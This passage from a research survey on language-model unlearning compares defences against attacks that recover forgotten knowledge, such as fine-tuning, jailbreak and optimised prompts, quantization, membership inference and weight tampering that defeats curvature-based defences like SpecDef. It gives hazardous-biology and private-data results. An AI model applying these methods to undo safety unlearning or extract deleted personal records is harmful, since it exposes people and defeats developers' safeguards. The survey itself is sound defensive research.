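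Sheshadri and colleagues found a similar benefit when they made Llama-2-7B forget the Harry Potter books. They scored the model's familiarity with the books from 0 to 1. The disturbance lowered familiarity from 0.116 to 0.039 when the prompt included a summary of the books, from 0.038 to 0.012 in Spanish, and from 0.066 to 0.034 with jailbreak prompts. The model had scored between 0.46 and 0.68 on these tests before unlearning, so ordinary unlearning accounted for most of the drop. The disturbance also lowered the model's general knowledge score from 45.6% to 43.9%.

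### Choosing the layer and the number of steps

Yuan and colleagues got the best results when they disturbed a layer near the input. A disturbance there passes through more of the network and can change the answer more. As they moved the disturbance towards the output, the results approached those of ordinary unlearning. Disturbing the input representations, before the first layer, didn't help. Yuan and colleagues think this is because it alters the whole question, whereas an attacker usually adds something to it.

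Recall of forgotten facts fell at first as more steps were used to find the disturbance, then rose again. Even a small random disturbance with no search was better than none, so some of the benefit may come from noise alone. These tests used a single unlearned model, so the best settings may not suit other models.

Other researchers chose different layers. Li, Zhang and colleagues (*AGTAO*, 2026) got their best results by disturbing layer 10 of Llama-2-7B and found that disturbing the first three layers did little. Sheshadri and colleagues usually disturbed four evenly spaced layers at once, but when they combined the method with RMU, they disturbed the activations just before the layer that RMU changes. They report that the results depend on the dataset and the size of the disturbance, which makes the method hard to tune.

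### Membership leakage

Protection against prompts doesn't necessarily hide which texts a model trained on. RWKU tests this with two sets of text that the model probably saw in training. Forget-member texts are about the person to forget, and retain-member texts are about other things. The score is based on the model's loss, so Jin and colleagues take a higher score to mean that the model is less likely to have kept the text. Yuan and colleagues report these scores for Llama-3.1-8B:

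| Method | Forget-member score | Retain-member score | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 223.5 | 218.2 | 5.3 |
| NPO | 241.4 | 220.5 | 20.9 |
| AdvNPO | 108.3 | 86.9 | 21.4 |

In the paper's table, a higher forget-member score counts as better, as it does in the benchmark, but in the main text a lower score counts as better. By the benchmark's definition, AdvNPO made texts about the forgotten person look more familiar than they did before any unlearning.

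That doesn't prove membership became easier to infer. The score for unrelated texts fell even further, so the difference between the two sets stayed almost the same as under NPO. A membership attack compares texts from the training data with texts from outside it, and neither column includes outside texts. The effect also varied between models, and on Llama-3-8B AdvNPO raised the forget-member score slightly, from 263.3 to 270.1.

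The choice of training text may explain part of the result. RWKU supplies no forget set, so researchers usually train on descriptions that the model itself writes about the person. When Jin and colleagues ran gradient ascent on these descriptions, the forget-member score on Llama-3-8B rose only from 226.7 to 258.6. With Wikipedia text, it rose to 1,640.9, but the model forgot no more of the facts. Making a model treat the original texts as unfamiliar can therefore be a separate task from making it forget the facts.

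MUSE gives clearer evidence because it compares each model with a retrained one. On its news articles, Yuan and colleagues found a privacy score of −25.4% for NPO and −95.5% for AdvNPO. A score of zero would match the retrained model, and the original model scored −99.8% before unlearning. If the retrained model's membership-inference AUC is 0.47, the NPO and AdvNPO scores correspond to AUCs of about 0.35 and 0.02. An attacker who reverses the ranking would get 0.65 and 0.98, so AdvNPO leaked membership almost completely. It did withhold answers better than NPO, scoring 6.1 on forget-set questions compared with 9.4.

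Yuan and colleagues chose which version of each model to test by how well it forgot and how much ability it kept, without considering privacy. Stopping at a different point might have given a smaller difference. When they added a retain loss that penalises changed predictions, the disturbance improved the privacy score from −97.7% to −82.2%, which still indicates a severe leak.

Li and colleagues report better results for latent adversarial training. Across three membership attacks, the average AUC was 0.55 on both news articles and TOFU's fictional authors, while retraining gave 0.47 on both. However, a few records can be badly exposed even when the average AUC is close to 0.5.

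### Later tests of latent adversarial training

Che and colleagues tested RMU with and without latent adversarial training on Llama-3-8B. They ran five kinds of prompt attack and six that altered the activations or weights. The table gives accuracy on the WMDP biology questions, including the highest score that any attack of each kind reached.

| Method | Before attack | After best prompt attack | After best attack on the model itself |
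|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70% | 75% | 71% |
| RMU | 26% | 34% | 57% |
| RMU with latent adversarial training | 32% | 39% | 64% |

The disturbance didn't help against prompt attacks. The best one raised the score by eight points for plain RMU and by almost as much, seven points, with the disturbance. The model with the disturbance also started from a higher score, so it revealed more after every kind of attack.

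Sheshadri and colleagues had found instead that the disturbance improved RMU's forgetting on Zephyr-7B and slowed relearning. Fine-tuning on two forget-set examples, up to 20 times, undid an average of 59.9% of the forgetting with the disturbance and 74.7% without it. The two studies used different models and settings, and the method's sensitivity to tuning may explain some of the disagreement.

Li and colleagues compared latent adversarial training with other methods on TOFU. They measured remaining knowledge by averaging four scores, including word overlap and the probability of the correct answer.

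| Method | Remaining knowledge | General ability |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.91 | 0.59 |
| Retraining | 0.29 | 0.58 |
| NPO with retain loss | 0.20 | 0.53 |
| RMU | 0.14 | 0.45 |
| Latent adversarial training | 0.05 | 0.41 |
| AGTAO | 0.01 | 0.59 |

Latent adversarial training removed more knowledge than RMU but left the model less capable. On Zephyr-7B, it also lowered accuracy on ordinary computer-security questions from 65% to 46%, a loss of neighbouring knowledge much like the one on RWKU. A model that had never seen the authors has a remaining-knowledge score of 0.29, so a much lower score may be a sign of over-unlearning, although Li and colleagues treat lower scores as better.

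AGTAO is designed to avoid this damage. It begins with ordinary unlearning and adds the disturbance only when the gradient of the loss is small, because starting too early can make training unstable. It also penalises updates in which forgetting and retaining pull the weights in opposite directions. Without the delay, the remaining-knowledge score rose from 0.01 to 0.60.

With the disturbance removed altogether, AGTAO scored 0.94, slightly higher than the model before unlearning. This version had evidently failed to unlearn, since NPO with a retain loss reached 0.20 without any disturbance. The comparison therefore doesn't show how much the disturbance contributes.

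A model's resistance to prompts is also little evidence that it will resist fine-tuning. Qian and colleagues tested AdvNPO and a version of RMU called AdvRMU, and found it easier to defend against altered inputs than altered weights. *BLADE* (2026) presents a different unlearning method that resisted rewordings, optimised prompts and membership attacks. Its protection weakened when an attacker fine-tuned the model on the forget set.

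A model may resist prompts more fully if its developer plans for deletion before training. *Natively Unlearnable Large Language Models* (2026) describes models with components called sinks, which the developer can switch off to remove a particular body of text. With the Harry Potter sink off, the model resisted prompts optimised to make it reproduce text from the books. Unlike this approach, latent adversarial unlearning works on models that were not designed for deletion.

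## How do the defences compare on one benchmark?

PrivUB is the first benchmark to include defences against all three kinds of leakage, and none of the defences did well. The results don't show which defence is best, because each one was tested only against the kinds of attack it was designed to stop.

Qian and colleagues introduced the PrivUB benchmark in December 2025. They built it because researchers usually test a new attack under conditions they choose themselves, which can make it look better than older attacks. PrivUB covers 21 attacks and defences, 10 unlearning methods, 11 datasets and 10 models, from small image classifiers to a language model with 13 billion weights. Most of the benchmark concerns attacks, and the defences come from only four papers.

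### What leaks without a defence

The main tests of membership inference and reconstruction used exact retraining, so incomplete forgetting can't explain the results. In the membership test, the attacker tried to tell which images the developer had removed from a classifier's training data. The table gives the attack's accuracy, where 50% is what guessing would score.

| What the attacker sees | Attack | Chest X-rays | Faces | CIFAR-10 |
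|---|---|---|---|---|
| All probabilities, original model only | Baseline | 50.0% | 50.3% | 50.2% |
| All probabilities, both versions | Chen and colleagues | 56.7% | 66.3% | 60.7% |
| Labels only, both versions | Chen and colleagues | 50.2% | 52.8% | 50.2% |
| Labels only, both versions | Lu and colleagues | 81.3% | 68.0% | 93.7% |

The original model alone revealed almost nothing, but comparing it with the retrained model revealed many of the removed images. The best attack, which Lu and colleagues published in 2022, needed only the predicted labels. It uses adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly to change the model's prediction. Such attacks typically measure how much an image must change before its predicted label changes, and use that distance in place of the hidden probabilities.

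The 93.7% on CIFAR-10 bears out the warning by Chen and colleagues that publishing only labels might not stop a persistent attacker.

The same attack raises a question about the tests of CRFU, in which Wang and colleagues treated an image's representation as the most an attacker could learn from. An attacker can submit many altered copies of an image and get an answer for each one, and the original image's representation doesn't limit what the attacker can learn from those answers combined.

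The reconstruction test used a small image classifier. The table gives the average squared error, so lower figures mean a more successful attack.

| What the attacker has | Attack | Chest X-rays | Faces | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probabilities, original model only | Baseline | 0.191 | 0.248 | 0.264 |
| Probabilities, both versions | TAPE | 0.050 | 0.038 | 0.017 |
| Weights, original model only | Baseline | 0.208 | 0.245 | 0.265 |
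| Weights, both versions | Hu and colleagues | 0.064 | 0.075 | 0.062 |
| Weights, both versions | Du and colleagues | 0.030 | 0.141 | 0.109 |

Without access to the weights, TAPE, an attack published in 2025, had the lowest error on two of the three datasets, though it needs a similar dataset and knowledge of the model's architecture. The attack by Du and colleagues was designed for text, and Qian and colleagues adapted it to images.

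However, the baselines are easy to beat. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, their standard deviation on CIFAR-10 is about 0.25, so a plain grey square would have an average squared error of about 0.25², or 0.06. The attack by Hu and colleagues did no better than the grey square, which fits their finding that retraining usually hides a single image from their attack. TAPE's error was less than a third of the grey square's, so it evidently recovered real detail.

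Qian and colleagues also tested knowledge leakage, mainly on language models. They fine-tuned unlearned versions of Zephyr-7B on unrelated web text, text from the retain set or part of the forget set. All three brought back hazardous knowledge, and using part of the forget set usually worked best. Quantization, which stores the weights at lower precision, also brought back some knowledge, but generally less.

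Altered inputs also recovered answers that unlearning was meant to remove. On RWKU's questions about famous people, prompts optimised to recover an answer generally did better than fixed ones, such as those that translated the question or added five worked examples.

### Greater exposure of retained records

Retraining also made many of the retained images easier to identify. Qian and colleagues removed a random 10% of an image classifier's training data and retrained the classifier. They tested the remaining images before and after retraining with LiRA, the per-record attack on which U-LiRA is based. LiRA detected a larger increase in exposure than a version of the same attack that needs less compute, so a developer who runs only that version could underestimate the harm.

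Xue et al. and Fu et al. found that retained records were at risk from an attacker who compares the model before and after deletion. LiRA needs only the later version, so the added exposure can also harm people whose data was in the model even if the attacker never saw the original.

Removing records at random may understate the danger. An attacker who controls some of the training data could choose which records to withdraw, and earlier work found that removing the most exposed records leaves others more exposed. None of the defences in PrivUB is meant to protect retained records.

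### Which defence faced which leak

The table shows what Qian and colleagues tested each defence against.

| Defence | Type of leak | How the attacker gets at it | Models |
|---|---|---|---|
| CRFU (compression) | Membership inference | Compares the original and unlearned models | Image classifiers |
| CRFU (compression) | Data reconstruction | Compares the original and unlearned models | Image classifiers |
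| NPO with SAM | Knowledge leakage | Alters the weights | Language models |
| TAR | Knowledge leakage | Alters the weights | Language models |
| AdvNPO and AdvRMU | Knowledge leakage | Alters the inputs | Language models |

PrivUB covers only six of the 20 possible combinations of five defences and four routes of attack. It tests the two privacy attacks, membership inference and reconstruction, only against compression on image classifiers. It tests the two knowledge attacks, altered weights and altered inputs, only against defences for language models. A hospital that wants to remove a patient's notes from a language model would therefore learn little from these results about which defence to choose.

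### How the defences performed

Qian and colleagues present the defence results as charts and conclude that all the defences had limited effect. They also found that altered inputs were easier to defend against than altered weights, and that SAM lost much of its effect as the attacker used more samples.

Their comparison of input and weight attacks is indirect, because the two kinds were tested on different defences. Che and colleagues provide better evidence, since they ran both kinds on the same models. They tested eight unlearning methods on Llama-3-8B. The best prompt attack raised the hazardous-biology score by an average of 4.5 points, while the best attack on activations or weights raised it by 34.

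TAR was the only one of the eight methods that kept the second figure low, at eight points. But the model it produced scored only 0.12 out of 1 for conversation, compared with 0.78 for the original model, and its writing was often not fluent. A model in that state is hard to attack partly because it has little ability left for an attack to recover.

The finding about SAM agrees with the relearning test that Fan and colleagues ran when they introduced the defence. That test suggests that the variety of the attacker's data matters as well as the amount of training. With SAM, fine-tuning once on 60 samples undid about 76% of the forgetting. Fine-tuning three times on 20 samples, also 60 examples in total, undid only about 39%. Without SAM, both attacks undid nearly all of the forgetting. SAM therefore gives more protection against someone who has only a few relevant texts, but many published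 papers describe WMDP's subjects.

The conference paper doesn't discuss how much the defences reduce general ability, and it leaves further experimental details to a longer version. It also doesn't describe any attack adapted to a particular defence, so even the limited protection that Qian and colleagues report could be an overestimate.

### Combining attacks

Attackers can combine methods. Qian and colleagues fine-tuned an unlearned language model on part of the forget set, then attacked it with altered prompts. Every kind of prompt recovered more than it had before the fine-tuning. Qian and colleagues don't say whether the combination also recovered more than fine-tuning alone, so it's unclear how much the prompts contributed.

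They also combined attacks aimed at different leaks. They had altered images slightly to recover forgotten labels, and the same technique greatly improved a membership attack that uses only labels.

PrivUB doesn't test combined attacks on any defence. A defence against altered inputs may depend on weights that the attacker can change first. For example, fine-tuning may weaken AdvNPO's resistance and make ordinary prompts work again. Developers could also combine defences, but PrivUB doesn't test that either.

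### What a full grid would add

Testing every defence against every leak would show whether a defence against one attack also protects against others or makes them more effective. Fan, Wang and colleagues (2025) did part of this for knowledge leakage in *Large Language Model Unlearning Under the Microscope*. They unlearned hazardous biology from Llama-3-8B with 12 methods, then tested the resulting models with relearning on the forget set, fine-tuning on unrelated tasks, and optimised prompts.

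Defences often helped against attacks they weren't designed for. For example, adding SAM to NPO made the model more resistant to prompt attacks as well as to fine-tuning. RMU with latent adversarial training was the exception, as it did not consistently improve on plain RMU. Methods that resisted relearning also tended to resist prompt attacks, but resistance to unrelated fine-tuning predicted this less well.

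A smaller test by the same researchers shows how much a ranking can depend on the attack. They unlearned the same subject from a Qwen model with 14 billion weights. The table gives the model's score on the hazardous-biology questions, where lower is better.

| What happened after unlearning | NPO | RMU |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 36% | 32% |
| Fine-tuning on the forget set | 69% | 79% |
| Fine-tuning on maths problems | 60% | 32% |
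| Fine-tuning on judging whether one sentence follows from another | 70% | 35% |
| Fine-tuning on the sentiment of film reviews | 53% | 36% |
| Quantization | 36% | 29% |

NPO held up somewhat better than RMU when the attacker had text from the forget set. But fine-tuning on tasks unrelated to biology restored much of the knowledge that NPO had suppressed and almost none of the knowledge that RMU had suppressed. On this evidence, a developer worried about deliberate attacks might prefer NPO, while one whose customers fine-tune models for ordinary work should prefer RMU.

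General ability also matters to that choice. After unlearning, the NPO model solved none of a set of school maths problems, while the RMU model solved 90%. Their scores on a multiple-choice test of general knowledge were close, at 72% and 76%, so a benchmark that relied on multiple choice would have missed most of the damage. When Fan and colleagues put an open-ended biology question to the Llama model unlearned with NPO, it repeated a meaningless string.

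The grid would also need several datasets. Quantizing the weights to four bits each left NPO's score on hazardous biology at 28% on Llama-3-8B, but on the Harry Potter books in MUSE, it raised the score on forgotten questions from 2.1 to 30.3. The model may matter as well as the dataset, since Qian and colleagues found that quantization could recover hazardous knowledge from Zephyr-7B.

Each combination would also need a strong attack with well-chosen settings. In *TamperBench*, Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) show how much this matters in a related problem, keeping models from complying with harmful requests after someone alters them. They ran 40 trials to search for the best settings for each attack on each model, and counted an attack only if the model kept at least 90% of its general knowledge score. For each of the 21 models they tested, at least one attack produced a score above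 0.74 on a harmfulness scale from 0 to 1.

The same study shows that a defence can look excellent against a weak attack. The researchers tuned Booster against an attacker limited to 64 steps and to data that was 2% harmful. On one Qwen model, the tuned defence lowered the harmfulness score from 0.56 to 0.07. Without those limits, the attack still reached at least 0.82. A grid that uses one fixed attack per combination could therefore show either result, depending on the attack chosen.

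Running so many attacks on every defence would take a lot of work, but a developer may not need them all. When Che and colleagues ran 11 attacks on 65 unlearned models, three underlying factors explained 89% of the variation in how well the attacks worked. Some attacks therefore duplicate others, so a few well-chosen ones could replace the rest. Che and colleagues also found that a short fine-tuning attack usually recovered more knowledge than the best prompt attack, so the amount it recovers can serve as a cautious estimate of what an unknown prompt might recover.

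That shortcut works only for knowledge leakage, because none of the 11 attacks tests membership or reconstruction. Privacy tests of the language-model defences would therefore be the most useful addition to PrivUB. For example, it has no membership test of AdvNPO, although Yuan and colleagues' results on news articles point to a severe leak. A developer who relied on the benchmark could choose AdvNPO because it resists prompts, and expose the people named in the deleted records.

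## Why does forgotten knowledge come back despite the defences?

Forgotten knowledge comes back mainly because most unlearning methods suppress it and leave much of it in the weights. The same attacks usually recover far less from models that never learned the material, which is the clearest evidence for this explanation. Researchers have suggested that suppression is so easy to undo because unlearning may change the features of a model's activations that fine-tuning restores fastest, or may change weights that ordinary text also uses. According to a theoretical result from February 2026, a knowledgeable attacker can undo a broad class of defences that only slow relearning, and can do so with little effort.

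### Suppression and removal

In *PrivUn*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested whether unlearning removes personal details or only hides them. They fine-tuned Llama-3.2-3B, an open model with three billion weights, on news articles and on personal details, such as email addresses, from the energy company Enron's published emails. They then tried to remove a fifth of the details with each of 19 unlearning methods. They tried to recover the removed details by asking the model directly, adding worked examples to the prompt, or fine-tuning the model on 50 samples. The table gives the share of details recovered and a word-overlap score on news questions that the model should still answer.

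| Model | Direct question | Prompt with examples | Fine-tuning | News questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 14.5% | 29.9% | 60.6% | 27.4 |
| Gradient ascent | 0.5% | 0.5% | 54.3% | 26.7 |
| NPO | 0.5% | 0.2% | 56.8% | 23.8 |
| RMU | 0.0% | 0.0% | 18.3% | 8.4 |
| Retraining | 0.02% | 5.0% | 13.1% | 26.7 |

The NPO model looks about as safe as the retrained one to someone who can only write prompts. But fine-tuning, with the same three passes through the attacker's data, recovered more than four times as many deleted details from the NPO model as from the retrained one. The retrained model's 13% shows what the attack can recover without information left over from unlearning. Some addresses may be guessable because they follow a company pattern, or Llama's original training data may have included the public Enron emails. Most of the NPO model's additional 44 points probably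 come from information that NPO left in the weights.

The paper puts more emphasis on the gap between how much knowledge direct questions and fine-tuning reveal, which exceeded 50 points for 15 of the 19 methods. However, the gap was already 46 points before any unlearning, because direct questions reveal only part of what a model knows. Comparing each method with retraining better shows what unlearning failed to remove.

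The researchers also compared each layer's activations before and after unlearning, on a scale where 1 means the two models represent the inputs in the same way. With NPO, the similarity stayed above 0.98 until layer 24 of 28, then dropped sharply. They call this shallow forgetting, because the earlier layers still process the private text much as they did before. RMU changed the layers more, with a similarity of 0.83 at layer 20, and resisted fine-tuning much better. But the RMU model also lost most of its ability to answer the news questions, so some of that resistance may reflect damage to the model.

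They then tried to make the model forget more deeply without the damage, by pulling the activations from layer 20 onwards back towards their values before the model learned the private data. Fine-tuning recovered 34% of the details, and the score on news questions stayed at 27.7. This method requires a copy of the model from before it saw the data, which a developer won't have if the data was part of the original training.

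### Effects on records nobody asked to remove

Unlearning also suppressed personal details that were not on the list given to the method. After NPO, direct questions recovered 0.5% of both the listed and the unlisted details, while fine-tuning recovered 57% of the listed details and 58% of the unlisted ones. Chen, Wang and colleagues call this a ripple effect.

Similarity between gradients predicted how much the model forgot about a person much better than the person's position in the email network did. The correlation for gradient similarity was 0.73 with gradient ascent and 0.55 with NPO. For network position it was almost zero (−0.05), although the researchers had expected that forgetting might spread between people who emailed each other.

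Some correlation of this kind is to be expected. Suppose one step of gradient ascent changes the weights by η · g, where g is the gradient of the loss on the listed records and η is the learning rate. If another record has gradient g′, its loss rises by about

η · (g · g′)

so the records whose gradients point in a similar direction to g are forgotten most. All the Enron questions followed the same template, which probably made their gradients alike. The model may have learned to stop giving addresses in reply to that kind of question, without losing the addresses themselves.

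The ripple effect can help a developer who can't find every record. When the researchers applied gradient ascent to only the 10% of details with the largest gradients in the average direction, recovery by fine-tuning fell to 32%, about the same as when they used a random half of the details. The effect was less uniform across TOFU's invented authors. After NPO, fine-tuning recovered 38% of the listed birthplaces and dates of birth but only 17% of the unlisted ones, although NPO had never trained on the unlisted ones.

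### Changes in dominant and minor components

Unlearning may also be easy to reverse because of which parts of an activation it changes. In *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks*, Xiao, Xu and colleagues (2026) recorded the activations of Llama-3.1-8B on forget-set text and used principal component analysis to find the directions in which they vary most. A few dominant components account for most of the variation. Xiao and colleagues argue that these carry what many texts share, such as their topic, while the many minor components carry what is particular to one text.

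For each component, they measured how much of the change from unlearning an attack reversed:

recovery = (value after unlearning − value after relearning) / (value after unlearning − original value)

Unlearning mostly changed the dominant components, and relearning often reversed more than 90% of those changes. (If unlearning lowers a value from 10 to 2 and relearning raises it to 9, the recovery is 7/8, or about 88%.) Relearning reversed much less of the change in the minor components. The pattern was similar for gradient ascent, NPO and RMU.

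Their theory explains this by the amount of variation. If a component has variance σ², then after T steps of relearning

recovery ≈ 1 − e^(−c·σ²·T)

where c is a positive constant. Suppose an attack is long enough to reverse 90% of the change in a dominant component. It would reverse only about 2% in a component with a hundredth of the variance, and would need a hundred times as many steps to reach 90%.

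Under this formula every component eventually recovers, so it explains only a delay in recovery. Xiao and colleagues also argue for a lasting effect, because different texts push a minor component in different directions and their gradients cancel out. An attacker therefore can't rebuild the details of one text by training on others. This argument applies only if the attacker doesn't have that text. The whole analysis also treats the model as approximately linear, an approximation that works best when training changes the model only a little.

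Minor component unlearning (MCU) applies this idea by subtracting the dominant components of the activations, including the direction of the average activation, before computing the forget loss. For example, if an activation is (10, 3) and the dominant direction is (1, 0), the loss uses only (0, 3). Changing the dominant part would then do little to reduce the loss.

Xiao and colleagues added MCU to RMU and to MLP Breaking, which turns the outputs of certain network blocks away from their original direction. They also combined MCU with an earlier technique, collapse of irrelevant representations (CIR), which removes common directions from each weight update. The attacker fine-tuned on 80% of the forget set, and the test used the other 20%, so the attacker's data didn't contain the answers to the test questions. The table gives accuracy on four-option questions before and after the attack.

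| Method | Cybersecurity | Biology |
|---|---|---|
| None | 57.6% | 64.0% |
| RMU | 28.7% → 54.6% | 26.7% → 49.8% |
| RMU with MCU | 28.8% → 53.9% | 28.0% → 48.7% |
| MLP Breaking | 27.3% → 55.8% | 29.9% → 58.8% |
| MLP Breaking with MCU | 26.0% → 52.0% | 29.1% → 57.5% |
| MLP Breaking with CIR | 20.2% → 37.2% | 22.1% → 29.7% |
| MLP Breaking with CIR and SAM | 26.2% → 28.5% | 25.9% → 31.4% |
| MLP Breaking with CIR and MCU | 25.9% → 31.6% | 22.8% → 26.4% |

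MCU on its own helped by only one to four points. Most of the improvement came from CIR, and MCU added a little more. The dominant components seem to matter, though, because subtracting the same number of random or middle-ranked components instead gave a cybersecurity score of about 37% after relearning, no better than with CIR alone.

SAM's gains were inconsistent. On cybersecurity, MLP Breaking with CIR did better with SAM than with MCU. On biology, SAM made the same combination slightly worse. It lowered the score of RMU with CIR after relearning from 47.6% to 33.0%, but the model also lost some general knowledge. On the dates of historical events, adding SAM to plain RMU raised the score after relearning from 64.3% to 65.6%.

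All of these comparisons rest on few questions. The filtered test sets held 203 questions on cybersecurity and 144 on biology, which leaves about 41 and 29 respectively for the final test. A difference of two or three points between methods is therefore weak evidence that one is better.

Xiao and colleagues also tested an attacker who has the original model and trains the unlearned one to reproduce its activations. With CIR and MCU, the biology score rose to only 28.0%. This test is a useful check on the theory, but an attacker who has the original model can get the forgotten knowledge directly from it.

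### Why forgotten examples make relearning stronger

Chen, Hsieh and colleagues (2026), in *Distance Is Not Enough*, attribute the robustness of unlearning to which weights it changes. They had models with one billion weights forget some of TOFU's authors, then fine-tuned the models for one pass over the retain set, the forget set or both. The table gives extraction strength, the measure used to test gradient sealing, here on a scale from 0 to 1.

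| Method | Before attack | Retain set | Forget set | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retraining | 0.064 | 0.063 | 0.081 | 0.071 |
| Gradient ascent | 0.086 | 0.284 | 0.153 | 0.401 |
| NPO | 0.126 | 0.215 | 0.197 | 0.331 |
| RMU | 0.105 | 0.412 | 0.420 | 0.742 |

The retrained model hardly improved even when the attacker trained it on the exact test answers. One pass over those answers is evidently too little to teach them from scratch, so the other models' large gains show that they still contained much of the knowledge.

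The paper explains the effect of forgotten examples through the way a layer learns. A layer multiplies each input x by a weight w and adds up the results. During fine-tuning, the gradient for w is proportional to x. If x is zero whenever the model processes retain-set text, training on that text doesn't undo any change that unlearning made to w. Forgotten examples make x large again, so training on them can restore the weight.

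By this argument, the forget set should be the more dangerous data, but it wasn't always so when used alone. It is much smaller than the retain set, so one pass gives fewer training steps. After gradient ascent, the retain set also did more to repair the model's general ability, which may have helped the model to answer anything. Training on both sets recovered much more than training on either alone. On a three-billion-weight model, RMU's extraction strength rose to 0.123 with the retain set, 0.139 with the forget set and 0.755 with both. That model's general ability was intact before the attack, so repair can't explain the jump, and the argument about inactive weights doesn't fully explain it either.

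### Distance and the forget-retain alignment gap

How far unlearning moves a model's weights from their original values is not enough to judge how long it will last, because the distance doesn't show which weights moved. Earlier research had suggested that unlearning lasts longer if it moves the weights far. *Distance Is Not Enough* illustrates the problem by adding random noise to a model with 14 billion weights. The noise moved the model almost as far as one of the strongest unlearning runs, but accuracy on hazardous cybersecurity questions fell only from 58.3% to 56.2%. Relearning then had no effect because the model had forgotten almost nothing, but a developer who looked only at distance would have rated it highly robust.

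The proposed alternative is the forget-retain alignment gap. For each weight w, let f be the typical size of its input on forget-set text and r the typical size on retain-set text. The weight's importance to forgetting and to retaining is

F = |w| · f/r and R = |w| · r/f

Let D be the square of the change that unlearning made to the weight. Treating F, R and D as lists with one entry per weight,

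alignment gap = cosine similarity of F and D − cosine similarity of R and D

Suppose two weights both have size 1, with f = 4 and r = 1 for the first, and f = 1 and r = 4 for the second. F is then (4, 0.25) and R is (0.25, 4). If unlearning changes only the first weight, which matters more to the forget set, D is (1, 0) and the gap is about 0.94. If it changes both weights equally, the gap is zero, however large the change.

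Across 30 unlearned models, those with a larger gap tended to relearn less under the combined attack. The rank correlation between the gap and the rise in extraction strength was −0.78, where −1 would be a perfect inverse relationship, compared with −0.36 for distance. When the researchers' own method was left out, the correlation hardly changed for the gap, at −0.74, but weakened to −0.10 for distance.

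The gap is a coarse guide to which methods will last, however. Methods such as NPO and RMU change nearly all the weights a little and have a gap close to zero, so the gap mainly separates them from methods that delete selected weights. It is much less useful for comparing methods of the same kind.

The researchers also used the idea to build an unlearning method, forget-retain pruning, which zeroes the weights that matter most to the forget set and least to the retain set. On the one-billion-weight model, extraction strength reached only 0.201 under the combined attack, compared with 0.331 for NPO. But the model's score for general ability was 0.494 before the attack, below the retrained model's 0.596. Many weights evidently matter to both sets, so a developer can't delete all the knowledge in the forget set without losing some of the rest.

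### A limit on slowing an attacker down

Defences such as BECON try to make relearning slow. Rosati, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety*, studied how far that approach can go. A convergence rate describes how quickly training approaches a low loss. On a loss surface that curves upwards everywhere, the best method that uses only gradients is certain to succeed within about

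√(2L · d²/ε) steps

where L is the largest curvature, d is the distance to the weights the attacker wants, and ε is how far above the minimum the attacker is willing to stop. Strictly, this is a number of steps that is always enough, so a large value doesn't prove that every attack will be slow.

Rosati and colleagues concentrate on increasing L rather than d, because fine-tuning rarely has to move a large pretrained model far. A larger L means a more sharply curved surface, on which an attacker has to take smaller steps to avoid overshooting. This seems to conflict with SAM, which flattens the surface, but they doubt that simple flattening can work, because it lets the attacker use a higher learning rate.

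Their own defence, SpecDef, raises the curvature without changing the model's answers. Suppose a model multiplies its input by two weights, both equal to 1. SpecDef might multiply one weight by 10,000 and divide the other by 10,000, which leaves their product unchanged. Adding 0.0001 to the smaller weight, which is now 0.0001, doubles the output. The same step in the original model would change it by only 0.01%. Ordinary fine-tuning therefore overshoots so badly that it ruins the model. In the main test on hazardous biology, every attack failed in this way once the multiplier reached 2,500. SpecDef also blocks harmless fine-tuning.

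An attacker who understands the defence can undo it by spreading the large multiplier over extra layers. If the largest stretching factor of any layer is M, a network about k times as large can do the same calculation with a factor of only M^(1/k). For example, a network about three times as large can reduce a factor of a million to 100. When Rosati and colleagues applied a multiplier of 100,000 throughout a small model, the attacker needed a version about four times as large to restore normal fine-tuning. The theorem covers defences that work by stretching a network's weight matrices. Under common assumptions, such stretching is the only way to raise curvature without limit. The theorem doesn't rule out defences that remove information.

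Rosati and colleagues also re-tested nine published defences on Llama-3 models with eight billion weights, using five learning rates. The attacker trained the model on 1,020 WMDP biology questions, and the attack counted as successful once the model reached 60% accuracy on 255 others. The table shows the average number of steps this took for some of the methods.

| Method | Accuracy before attack | Lowest learning rate | Second lowest | Highest |
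|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 48% | 93 | 30 | 10 |
| RMU | 26% | Not reached in 510 | 40 | 23 |
| NPO | 28% | Not reached in 510 | 66 | 46 |
| NPO with SAM | 28% | Not reached in 510 | 73 | 63 |
| TAR | 29% | Not reached in 510 | 126 | 66 |

At the three highest rates, the attack succeeded against all nine defences. A researcher who tested only the lowest rate would have concluded that most of them worked. At that rate, even TAR, which is known to depend on the attacks used in its training, still held accuracy at 31% after 510 steps.

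The 60% target is higher than the original model's 48%, so the attack did more than restore what unlearning had hidden. Training on quiz questions can also teach a model shortcuts that don't require knowing biology. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) found that always choosing the longest answer scores 46% on these questions. The test is therefore good evidence that the defences don't block learning, but it overstates how much biology came back.

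### Models that never saw the data

O'Brien and colleagues avoided the need for unlearning by removing hazardous biology material from the data before training. They had a language model list key terms from 24,453 documents on the subject. A simple program flagged every training document that contained at least two of the terms, about 8% of the total. The strong filter discarded all the flagged documents. The weaker filter did the same for most of training, but in the final phase it kept flagged documents that a small classifier labelled harmless. Filtering added less than 1% to the total computation.

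They trained models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch on filtered and unfiltered text. The filtered models did as well as the unfiltered one on general tests. For comparison, they also applied circuit breaking to the unfiltered model. Like RMU, circuit breaking scrambles the activations on forget-set text. One version added latent adversarial training.

The filtered models resisted 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on about 300 million tokens of text on hazardous biology. O'Brien and colleagues report that this is more than ten times what existing post-training defences could withstand. Fine-tuning on unrelated Wikipedia articles quickly undid circuit breaking but had no effect on the filtered models' hazardous knowledge. Since those articles didn't cover hazardous biology, the knowledge that came back after circuit breaking must already have been in the weights, as in Qi and colleagues' re-test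 of TAR.

Rosati and colleagues got a less favourable result for the model with the strong filter. At their highest learning rate, its score on the biology questions rose from 41% to 62% in 126 steps, though it took longer than any of the nine unlearned models. The difference from O'Brien and colleagues' result probably comes largely from the test. Rosati and colleagues' attack used six questions per step, so it had not completed one pass through its 1,020 training questions, which seems too little to teach a missing subject. O'Brien and colleagues left out questions that other models could answer from the options alone, and their attacker trained on scientific text instead of quiz questions. Even so, the result shows that the 10,000 steps do not guarantee resistance to every kind of fine-tuning.

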